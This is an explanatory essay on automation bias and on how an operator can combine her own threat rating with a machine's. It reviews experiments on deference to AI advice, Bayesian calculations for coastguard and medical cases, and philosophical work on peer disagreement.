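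*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also combines the rates into an "appropriate reliance ratio", which divides the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. In the example this is 80/70, or 1.14. A ratio of 1 means the operator switches just as readily whether the machine is right or wrong. However, an operator who follows 8% of good advice and 7% of bad advice has the same ratio of 1.14, but would end with about 42 vessels correct instead of 60. Publishing both rates, with the number of cases behind each, is safer.

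Scoring is harder when there are more than two possible answers. In the vessel task described earlier, a ship could be friendly, uncertain or suspect. Suppose a ship is suspect, but the operator labels it friendly and the machine labels it uncertain. Both are wrong, but switching to the machine's answer brings the operator closer to the truth. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* counts a switch to a smaller error as good reliance when the task is estimating numbers, but treats all wrong answers alike in a multiple-choice exam. A coastguard would probably want the first kind of scoring, since a ship labelled "uncertain" gets a second look.

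A missed attacker and a misidentified airliner also count equally in the two rates. The operator's reliance on the machine endangers innocent people if most of her 28 bad switches were from "harmless" to "threat", and her own ship if most went the other way. Testers should therefore split the results by the machine's rating as well as by whether that rating was right.

### What it takes to run the test

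The test needs many contacts when the machine is accurate. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, the operator 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 contacts, they will disagree on about 140, and the machine will be wrong in only 45 of these. Getting the 40 cases of bad advice in the example would therefore take nearly 900 contacts. Even then, the estimate would be imprecise. If the operator resisted bad advice in 12 of the 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%.

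Experimenters can test for over-reliance by supplying wrong advice on purpose, and organisations can plant errors too. But people who see the machine fail often may become more watchful than operators who have worked with a dependable one for years. If nobody tells them the right answers, they may not notice the failures, and the test then measures what they assumed about the machine beforehand.

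The test also misses the errors that operator and machine will both make on about five of the 1,000 contacts, because these never appear as disagreements. Such shared errors are a danger when both depend on the same outdated record. The test can't detect most omission errors either, because it makes the operator look at every contact before seeing the machine's assessment. On a real watch, she might not look at a vessel unless an alarm sounded.

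Finally, some people change their answer simply because somebody asks twice. A good test includes contacts on which the operator answers a second time without receiving any advice.

### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people a partner whose advice contained no information. They presented the task as a series of drone flights. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally.

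The participant chose "enemy" or "ally" and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed with her, and she chose and rated her confidence again. The robot commented once more, and she decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The researchers programmed it to disagree in half the trials, regardless of who was right. When it introduced itself, the robot had told her that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were hers. Nobody told participants during the task whether their answers were correct.

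The first experiment used 135 undergraduates in a laboratory, and the second used 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

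Because the robot disagreed regardless of whether the students were right, it was correct in only about 28 of every 100 disagreements, and they would have done best to ignore it. The averages imply that they followed good advice about 72% of the time and resisted bad advice about 47% of the time, if their first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as in the others. These figures are rough because the same calculation gives inconsistent results for the online group, but they fit the researchers' finding that people in both experiments were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one.

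Participants also changed their answers mainly when they were unsure. Students who switched had an average initial confidence of 49, compared with 66 for those who didn't. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, even though it agreed at random and so gave them no evidence that they were right. A switch rate doesn't capture this effect, but an operator who becomes more confident without good reason may stop looking for evidence that she is wrong.

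Whether this is automation bias depends on what participants could have known. Their own evidence was the memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed, but this would have been difficult. A person who is only guessing will disagree with even a perfect partner about half the time, so an unsure participant may have taken six disagreements in 12 trials as a sign of her own poor memory. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If they believed the robot was better while they were answering, it was sensible to switch, and their mistake was believing that.

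Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. The researchers conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not merely to conform. However, participants gave the ratings after the task, and someone who has just deferred to a robot in half a dozen decisions has a reason to call it intelligent.

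The robot also put some social pressure on participants. In most versions it thanked them for changing their minds and repeated its disagreement if they didn't, and in the students' one practice trial the researchers had programmed it to agree with them. The experiments show that people readily defer to a confident partner when they are unsure and have no way to learn how good it is. Because there was no human partner for comparison, they do not show that people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. No one's life depended on the answers, though participants said they took the task seriously and were more willing to reverse an "enemy" judgement than an "ally" one.

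### Checking the reported fall in accuracy

UC Merced's press account, *Study* (2024), reports that first choices were right about 70% of the time and that final choices, made after the robot's advice, were right about 50% of the time. The second figure may be too low. If people are right 70% of the time at first and reverse two-thirds of their answers when the robot disagrees, whether or not those answers were right, they will end up right in about 43% of those trials. They will still be right in about 70% of the trials in which the robot agrees. Each kind makes up half the trials, so overall accuracy would be about 57%.

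In the paper, the lower accuracy figures apply only to trials in which the robot disagreed. The students' fall from 72.1% to 53.8% is close to the university's "70 to 50", but it leaves out the half of the trials in which the robot agreed and almost nobody changed an answer. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot agreed, final accuracy across all trials was about 63% for the students and about 53% for the online group. Random advice therefore lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points for the students and about twelve for the online group. The researchers' remark that the advice degraded accuracy by about 20% also applies only to the disagreements.

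The press account also opens by saying that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the paper reports that people did so in two-thirds of disagreements in the online experiment. That figure could mean that everyone gives way two times out of three, or that two-thirds of people always give way and the rest never do. These cases would call for different remedies, because an employer could hope to solve the problem by selecting the right people only in the second.

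### Bodies, faces and speech

Holbrook and colleagues found that a robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to how often students reversed their answers, although they had expected a physical robot to be more persuasive than a projected one. Half the students worked with a human-shaped robot 1.75 metres tall, which turned towards the images and gestured as it spoke. The others saw the same robot projected at the same height. Students rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.9.

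The online experiment varied how humanlike the robot was. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a box with cameras disagreed in the same conversational style, and 65.1% when the box showed its rating in a text window without reacting to what they did. The researchers report a modest effect of humanlike behaviour. If that effect is real, it came from the conversation, because people reversed their answers about as often with the talking box as with the humanoid. Designers could expect to prevent very few of these reversals by removing the face and voice.

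However, *"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023), a dissertation, found in an experiment with 119 people that working with an embodied robot was associated with higher self-reported trust and perceived workload. The tasks differed, so this doesn't contradict the null result for reversals, but it is a reason to measure reliance as well as reported trust.

### Nine thousand adults and an aircraft to identify

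In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a survey experiment to compare machine advice with human advice. About 1,000 adults took part in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only people in cities.

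Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a set of visible features. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with seven or ten seconds to look and some features partly or wholly hidden. After each first answer, most respondents received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Respondents in a control condition received no recommendation and answered only once.

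Respondents switched in 23% of the rounds with advice, including rounds in which the advice matched their first answer. Holbrook's participants switched in about 30% and 35% of all trials, which is the comparable measure. Holbrook's higher figures of 58 to 67% count only disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They built an index from respondents' familiarity with AI, their experience of using it and two quiz questions. They expected people who know nothing about AI to reject it, people who know a little to overrate it, and people who know a lot to judge it about right. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident. The predicted switch rate for AI advice rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

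The curve has the shape the researchers predicted. They interpret it as running from algorithm aversion through automation bias to well-judged reliance, but a switch rate can't establish that, because half the recommendations were wrong. The people who switched in 25% of rounds may have accepted more of the good ones, more of the bad ones, or both. In an appendix analysis of respondents who did poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error, rather than creating one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Blind switching would have corrected an error about 50% of the time, so those with more background did seem to be telling good advice from bad. But this analysis counts only switches, so it doesn't measure how much good advice they refused.

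The estimate of 16% for the most knowledgeable respondents is also based on few people, so it deserves less confidence than the rise from 20% to 25%. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

The results for human advice complicate any claim about automation. Respondents switched more often for the human analyst than for the AI when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but more often for the AI when they described it as still in training. The description of testing mattered most to respondents who already trusted AI. Those with below-average trust paid it little attention, so telling them about testing might do little to prevent under-reliance.

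A more basic limitation is that most respondents could hardly do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. In the harder test rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could have confirmed the advice by looking. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and respondents who got every practice round right switched less often for AI advice (18%) than those who got none right (over 25%). West Point cadets averaged 77% on the same practice rounds three years later, although Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the public by arguing that there is no reason to expect people who identify aircraft professionally to perform this task differently.

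### The West Point comparison

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with the cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 public survey, across the nine countries, who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier, checkable rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds counted (20 of 516), and the comparison group did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592).

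These rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. A regression restricted to 870 easier rounds with wrong AI advice estimated that cadets followed that advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0 to 21.3%). The model adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and attitudes to AI. A second version with a different statistical form gave a similar gap of about ten percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

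The cadets may have resisted bad advice better than the public by a wider margin than the regression shows. When there are only two options, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The regression appears to include rounds in which the respondent had already made the same mistake as the machine, and the public, being less accurate, would have had more of those rounds. The cadets therefore probably had more chances to be misled and still made fewer of these errors.

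Their better practice scores also suggest that the cadets may simply have been better at the task. A cadet who can see that the wing tip is the wrong shape doesn't need to understand AI to reject the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, and the gap remained. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone who guesses has about a one in five chance of getting at least four right, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the difference in ability.

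Kahn and colleagues favour military training combined with education about AI as the explanation, but their own regression gives it weak support. Neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, one would expect it to show some effect, although a straight-line model could miss the kind of curve that Horowitz and Kahn found. Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public lived in nine countries. The surveys were also three years apart, a period in which public use of AI chatbots spread rapidly. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technical knowledge and that the average person has changed little. The first point is sound, but how well people can read a wing shape is a separate matter from how readily they accept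 an AI's identification of the aircraft.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. Both advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment, so paying attention to the label could not improve the cadets' answers. Kahn and colleagues take this attention as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an organisation that tests its systems honestly. Whether the advice came from an AI (6.5%) or a human analyst (6.1%) made no significant difference to how often the cadets switched. Much of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

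The paper's summary of the data gives switch rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but its account of the results gives 6.5% and 11.6% for the same people. The lower figures presumably count only switches towards the advice, which would mean that many respondents changed answers the adviser had just confirmed. Careless clicking could explain this, and is a risk in an online survey with nothing at stake.

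The result for algorithm aversion is less secure than the one for automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 520 rounds with AI advice. Only about 260 of these should have been disagreements, because the advice was randomly right half the time, but the table has 516.

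It therefore seems to include rounds in which cadet and machine agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept hers may have been counted as rejecting correct advice. This would explain why the supposed aversion rate is so high and so similar in two groups that differ in almost everything else. The comparison of commission errors does not have this problem, because a respondent made such an error only by changing a right answer to a wrong one. Measuring how often cadets refuse good advice would require dividing their refusals by the number of rounds in which they were initially wrong and the machine was right.

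### Evidence from serving personnel

Few cadets have had to identify a contact on a real watch. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and officers later in their careers. The pilots in Mosier's simulator studies were closer to working operators, but a simulated flight with one or two planted failures produces too few disagreements to estimate both rates for any one pilot.

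More recent research on the US military has concentrated on attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paul Lushenko and earlier work by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow on cadets, which they summarise as finding that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how people should use and oversee it. Lushenko's 2025 study was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical cases whose features the researcher varies. This method can show which features make officers say they would trust a system, but an officer who favours strict oversight in a survey may still accept a wrong rating when tired and distracted on duty.

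A navy or coastguard could test its crews with recordings of past contacts that it has since identified. Operators would use their normal displays and machine partner, at their normal workload. Because the machine's past ratings would also be on record, the organisation could select enough cases where the machine was wrong without inventing bad advice. It would then have to report how common such errors are in ordinary service, because recordings chosen for the machine's mistakes would make both the machine and the operators who follow it look worse than they are.

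## How far a conflicting rating should change the assessment

Tests like these give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for the operator and for the machine. If the base rate is also known, and the two make errors independently, one can calculate how likely a disputed contact is to be hostile.

Suppose that 5% of the contacts in a coastguard's waters are hostile. The operator rates 70% of hostile contacts as threats, and 5% of harmless ones. The machine rates 90% of hostile contacts as threats, and 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the machine is no more likely to miss a hostile contact when the operator misses it than when she catches it, and no more likely to raise a false alarm when she does than when she doesn't.

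### Multiplying the odds

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that a contact is hostile divided by the probability that it is harmless. A base rate of 5% means prior odds of 1 to 19. Each rating multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that rating occurs with hostile contacts than with harmless ones:

final odds = prior odds × operator's likelihood ratio × machine's likelihood ratio

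| | Rating of "threat" | Rating of "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 | 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.32 |
| Machine | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11 |

If only the machine calls the vessel a threat, the final odds are 1/19 × 0.32 × 9, or about 0.15. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, here 13%. Counting 20,000 contacts gives the same answer:

| Who says "threat" | Hostile | Harmless | Probability hostile | Same ratings at a 50% base rate |
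|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 630 | 95 | 87% | 99% |
| Only the machine | 270 | 1,805 | 13% | 74% |
| Only the operator | 70 | 855 | 7.6% | 61% |
| Neither | 30 | 16,245 | 0.2% | 3% |

When the operator and the machine disagree about a contact, it is more suspicious than average, whichever of them raised the alarm. An operator who is fairly sure the machine is wrong should therefore still treat the vessel with more suspicion than usual.

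A vessel is more likely to be hostile when only the machine raises the alarm than when only the operator does, even though her alarm has the higher likelihood ratio because she gives fewer false alarms. The machine misses one hostile vessel in ten and the operator misses three in ten, so a "harmless" rating from the machine is stronger evidence against her alarm than a "harmless" rating from her is against the machine's.

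### Why the better judge's alarms are mostly false

The machine in this example is more sensitive than the operator, with a d′ of about 2.6 against her 2.2. But harmless vessels outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1, so two out of three of its alarms are false. An alarm raises the probability that a vessel is hostile from 5% to 32%, and the operator's disagreement lowers it to 13%. With the same accuracy, an alarm she disagrees with would be right more often than not only if more than about 26% of vessels were hostile.

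The operator and the machine disagree on 3,000 of the 20,000 contacts, and the "harmless" rating is correct in 2,660 of these. The machine is right in 38% of the disagreements, but this average is a poor guide to any one of them. The machine is right 13% of the time when it rates a contact "threat" and the operator rates it "harmless", and 92% of the time when the ratings are reversed.

The effect is stronger when threats are rarer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other has not been consulted, the chance of disease is 6.5%. An independent flag from the other raises it to 83.1%. If the other has examined the patient and found nothing, the chance is about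 2%.

### Errors that go together

Two judges who use the same radar will often make the same mistakes. Suppose the machine raises a false alarm on half of the harmless vessels that the operator wrongly flags, instead of one in ten. Their individual hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, and so do their joint results on hostile vessels. Both now raise false alarms on 475 harmless vessels instead of 95, and the probability that a vessel is hostile when both call it a threat falls from 87% to 57%.

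However, a disagreement now makes a real threat more likely than before. The probability that the vessel is a threat rises from 13% to 16% when only the machine says "threat", and from 7.6% to 13% when only the operator does. This is because many of the harmless vessels that would have caused a disagreement are now called threats by both.

If the organisation knows whether enough past contacts were hostile or harmless, it doesn't have to assume that the operator's and machine's ratings are independent. For each pair of ratings, such as "machine threat, operator harmless", it can divide the pair's rate among hostile contacts by its rate among harmless ones. This ratio replaces the two separate likelihood ratios.

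People seem to find it hard to allow for shared evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates towards them, but did not become more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

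In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, where 1 would be full weight, and their own evidence 0.88. At a weight of 0.26, a rating that should multiply the odds by 9 multiplies them by about 1.8. The radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although the researchers had told them that it used only the X-ray they were looking at.

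People who give a good adviser too little weight can still do worse with its advice than without it. Suppose that the AI gives a 30% chance of a disease that 10% of patients have. Taken alone, this is a reason for more concern. But a radiologist who has seen a shadow on the X-ray and put the chance at 50% has already counted the shadow. The AI's 30% is based on the same shadow, so it is probably a reason to lower her estimate. If she treats it as fresh evidence, she will raise her estimate instead. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although a correct combination would have lowered them.

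The study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five expert chest radiologists, since most of the diseases have no definitive test. A mistake common among experts would therefore count as a correct answer. Threat assessment can have the same problem if an organisation grades its operators by the opinions of senior officers who saw only the same radar picture.

Amin and colleagues worked out mathematically when double-counting does enough damage to make an AI harmful. In their model, the operator and the AI each average a number of clues, and the operator treats the AI's answer as independent of her own. If she already has fewer than half of the AI's clues, the AI helps her however weak it is. If she has more than half, a weak AI makes her worse. The minimum precision that the AI needs is

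(precision of prior knowledge + precision of her own evidence) × (2 × overlap − 1)

where overlap is the share of the AI's clues that she already has, and precision is one divided by the variance of the error. If her evidence is as precise as her prior knowledge and she already has two-thirds of the AI's clues, the AI has to be at least two-thirds as precise as she is before it helps. A person who combined the evidence correctly would never be worse off for having the AI.

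The model assumes bell curves and equally good clues, so it can't give an exact limit for a real radar room. For buyers, it still implies that a better classifier for the same radar will tend to repeat what the operator knows, because overlap stays about the same when an AI gets better at using the same pool of data. Adding a different sensor can reduce the overlap.

### Accuracy from other conditions

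The hit and false-alarm rates have to come from conditions like those on the day. Suppose haze triples the machine's false-alarm rate to 30% and changes nothing else. When only the machine reports a threat, the probability of a real one is now just under 5%, so the machine's alarm and the operator's disagreement roughly cancel out. An operator who still used the clear-weather rates would estimate 13%.

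The base rate also depends on which contacts reach the operator. If she sees only vessels that the machine has flagged, 32% of them are hostile, not 5%. She should start from 32% and not count the machine's alarm again.

Small tests add more uncertainty. If the operator raised five false alarms on 100 harmless contacts, her true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Her likelihood ratio, estimated at 14, could then be as low as 6 or as high as 32. Even if every other figure is exact, the probability of a real threat when she and the machine both rate a contact as a threat could be from 75% to 94%.

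An adversary can change these figures. A smuggler who knows the machine flags silent transponders will leave his on and follow a ferry route. Suppose this cuts the machine's hit rate from 90% to 30% but doesn't fool the operator. A "harmless" rating from the machine then has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 instead of 0.11, and a vessel that only the operator rates a threat has a 36% chance of being hostile instead of 7.6%. Past accuracy is least reliable here, because it was measured on smugglers who had not yet learned what to avoid. An adversary can also send out decoys to raise the false-alarm rate, or fake a transponder signal that misleads both the operator and the machine.

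### Confidence scores

Many machines give a score instead of a label. A score of 0.80 means an 80% probability that the contact is hostile only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of contacts with that score turn out to be hostile. If only 60% do, the operator should read a score of 0.80 as a 60% probability.

Even a calibrated score includes the base rate of the setting where it was calibrated. Suppose a score of 0.80 was accurate in an exercise where half the contacts were hostile. The prior odds were even, so the odds of 4 to 1 come entirely from the machine's evidence. Where only 5% of contacts are hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%. An operator who accepts the 0.80 there will greatly overestimate the threat.

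Good scores help separate strong evidence from weak. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) combined the judgements of people and language models on two forecasting tests, giving more weight to the more confident judgements. The combination did better than either alone, and adding a person improved the results of every group of models. This worked because confidence was well calibrated and the people and models made different mistakes.

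Operators can also give just a label while the machine gives probabilities. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) combined the two for photographs, using a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often people give each label to each kind of object. On average, the combination made fewer errors than the person or the classifier alone. In the vessel task described earlier, where people tended to label suspect ships "uncertain", such a table would show how much an operator's "uncertain" should raise suspicion.

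An operator has to record her own confidence before she sees the machine's rating, because even random agreement made Holbrook's participants more confident. If she combined that inflated confidence with the machine's rating, she would count that rating twice.

### How likely is likely enough to act

Suppose that responding to a harmless vessel costs A, and that responding to a hostile one would prevent harm M. If p is the probability that the vessel is hostile, the response is worthwhile on average when

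p × M > (1 − p) × A

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + M)

Agarwal and colleagues use an equivalent rule, under which radiologists should recommend treatment or follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. M should include only the harm that the response would prevent. If a patrol boat would arrive too late to stop an attack, the harm from that attack should not count in favor of sending the boat.

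The threshold depends on the response, so the same disagreement can justify one action and rule out another. With invented costs:

| Response | A : M | Threshold | Ratings that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a boat to look | 1 : 15 | 6% | An alarm from either |
| Order the vessel to stop | 1 : 9 | 10% | An alarm from the machine, or from both |
| Fire on the vessel | 4 : 1 | 80% | An alarm from both |

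The last row assumes that the operator's and the machine's ratings are independent. If they share false alarms as in the earlier example, the probability of a real threat when both report one is 57%. That is well below the threshold for firing, but a crew that wrongly assumed independence would fire.

Believing that a vessel is hostile is different from being justified in acting against it. An officer is right to send a boat to a vessel with a 7.6% chance of being hostile, even though she does not believe it is hostile. When the chance is 87%, a crew may reasonably believe that a vessel is hostile and still have no justification for sinking it. Thirteen in a hundred such vessels are harmless, a hostile vessel may not be about to attack, a warning may be enough, and the rules of engagement may require a positive identification first. Many people would also object to weighing a fishing crew's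 lives against the risk to one's own ship.

The operator and machine can therefore agree on the probability and still recommend different actions. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes an invented 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding. The accuracy of the AI's diagnosis can't settle the disagreement, because the choice also depends on which risks the patient should bear. The doctor may decide on a short course of treatment that neither had proposed at first. Similarly, a coastguard may follow a vessel instead of boarding or ignoring it.

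### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, disagreement between epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and consider each other equally good at judging it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considers two friends who have studied the same statistics and reached opposite conclusions about whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. He argues that each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as her own. David Christensen has defended a similar position. Views on which people should move towards a peer who disagrees are called conciliatory.

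Elga's main argument is that giving one's own view extra weight whenever one disagrees with a peer leads to an absurd result. After many disagreements, someone who does this will conclude that the peer made most of the mistakes, and so that she is the better judge, without ever having checked an answer. This is also a practical danger for an operator who rarely learns what a contact turned out to be. If she counts each disagreement as a machine error, her record of the machine's failures will be based only on her own opinions.

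Elga discusses the drawbacks of giving equal weight. Someone whose intelligent friends disagree about nearly every difficult question might have to suspend judgement on all those questions. Someone with 99 peers might also have to give her own careful thinking only a hundredth of the weight. Elga argues that the view does not require people to suspend judgement so widely.

Steadfast views allow people to stay closer to their original judgement when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly objects to equal weight because the original evidence still counts. Suppose the radar track and a photograph support a 20% probability that a vessel is hostile. One officer reads them correctly and says 20%, and her equally able colleague misreads them and says 80%. If they average their estimates, both arrive at 50%, and it makes no difference that one of them reasoned well. Kelly thinks the officer who read the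 evidence correctly is entitled to stay closer to 20%. But he accepts that peers should sometimes suspend judgement, as when two equally attentive spectators see different horses win a close race.

The main difficulty for Kelly is that the officer who made the mistake may feel just as sure. Christensen responds with a principle of independence, under which a reason for discounting the other person must not depend on the reasoning in dispute. An officer may discount a colleague's view because the colleague has been awake for thirty hours, but not because the photograph "clearly shows a trawler" if the photograph is what they disagree about. Kelly replies that following this principle can mean throwing away good evidence.

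According to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025), conciliatory views have had a largely negative reception since they were first proposed. One objection is that they undermine themselves. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so its supporters would have to become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, responds by making an exception for disagreements about disagreement itself. This objection matters little in an operations room, because operators don't have to settle disputes about epistemology with the machine.

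### What carries over to a machine

Averaging is usually the wrong way to combine an operator's rating with a machine's. In the coastguard example, the operator's alarm taken alone means a 42% chance that the vessel is hostile, and the machine's alarm taken alone means 32%. The average is 37%, but if their errors are independent, the two alarms together mean an 87% chance. Averaging makes more sense for the peers philosophers discuss, because they share all their evidence. A second opinion then adds no new facts and only helps to show whether someone has misread the existing ones.

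Machines rarely meet the definition of a peer. Pozzi and colleagues argue that the qualities philosophers use to compare people, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to AI systems, and that doctors and machines draw on different information and make different kinds of errors. But an operator doesn't need to decide whether the machine is her equal if she has a record of how often each has been right in similar disagreements. She can use that record in place of the assumption of equality between peers, and it meets Christensen's condition because it comes from contacts other than the one in dispute.

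Elga also describes advisers who lack information that one has. In his example, a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, unaware that he has been seeding the clouds. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore it. An operator can treat a machine's rating in the same way. Suppose the machine's alarm has raised the probability that a vessel is hostile to 32%, and the operator then hears its captain name the local harbour pilot. If harmless crews do this ten times as often as hostile ones, and the machine's rating does not include radio traffic, the probability falls to 4.5%.

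Elga adds that nobody should defer to an adviser unconditionally. He would believe a forecaster who predicted snow, but not one who predicted that it would rain eggplants. An operator can likewise reject a machine's classification of a lighthouse as an approaching aircraft, even if the machine's average accuracy is excellent.

Kelly's point about the original evidence also still applies, within limits. A hit rate of 70% describes the operator's ordinary judgements, and this vessel may not be ordinary. If she can see the crew hauling in nets, her "harmless" should count for more than usual. But she needs a record of how often she is right when she feels this sure, because people also feel sure when they are wrong. If her confident "harmless" ratings are 50 times as common with harmless vessels as with hostile ones, the probability that the vessel is hostile after the machine's alarm is about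 1% instead of 13%.

Pozzi and colleagues object to treating either the doctor or the machine as an authority whose judgment replaces the other evidence. The likelihood-ratio method avoids this because even a very accurate machine contributes only one factor to the odds. They also argue that agreement can be a problem, which is consistent with the calculation for shared errors.

An operator can use a machine's track record without knowing how it reaches its ratings. But she may then struggle to tell whether the record applies to this contact, and whether the rating already reflects the evidence she is about to add. In the radio example, if the machine had already taken the captain's call into account when it raised the alarm, the probability would stay at 32% instead of falling to 4.5%. If she can't tell whether it had, she can calculate both probabilities and compare them with the threshold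 for sending a boat. Here that threshold, 6%, lies between the two, so it is worth finding out what information the machine used.

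## Finding out why operator and machine disagree

Suppose a coastguard operator rates a vessel 50 out of 100 and her machine partner rates it 85. They may have different data, or weigh the same cues differently. They may use different thresholds or definitions of a threat. Or each rating may fit a different explanation of what the vessel is doing. These causes need different remedies, so the operator should look for the cause before she changes her rating. She can skip the search if both ratings call for the same action. For example, if a 6% chance of a threat is enough to send a patrol boat, she can do so at once, and its crew will probably learn more than she could by studying the ratings.

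| Possible cause | How to check | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Different data | Compare the sources and times behind the two ratings | Rating the contact again with the same current data |
| Different cue weights | List how far each cue moved each rating | Records of how often each cue went with a real threat |
| Different thresholds | Compare the scores behind the labels | A decision about how serious each kind of mistake is |
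| Different definitions | Imagine that every fact about the contact is known, and ask whether it would still count as a threat | A written definition |
| Different stories | Ask what each story predicts the contact will do next | An observation that fits one story much better than the other |

Data come first because they are usually the quickest to check, and because comparing cue weights makes little sense if one side never had the cue. On the Vincennes, which aircraft had sent the Mode II signal was a more useful question than how strongly such a signal points to a fighter. If the machine cannot take in something the operator knows, such as a radio call, she has to combine that evidence with its rating herself.

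Labels can make a small disagreement look large. If the operator and the machine both rate a vessel 60, but she calls a vessel a threat at 70 and the machine's designers set its threshold at 50, they will give opposite labels. More evidence might raise both ratings above 70, but it would not show which threshold is right.

Operator and machine can disagree and both be correct if they define "threat" differently. Suppose a yacht with a dead engine drifts into a closed zone. The machine labels it a threat because its designers defined a threat as any unauthorised vessel in the zone, while the operator calls it harmless because nobody aboard intends harm. The machine's definition may also be implicit in its training data. If the developers counted every vessel that the coastguard had boarded as a threat, the machine's score predicts boardings and will reflect any bad habits the coastguard had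 in choosing which vessels to board.

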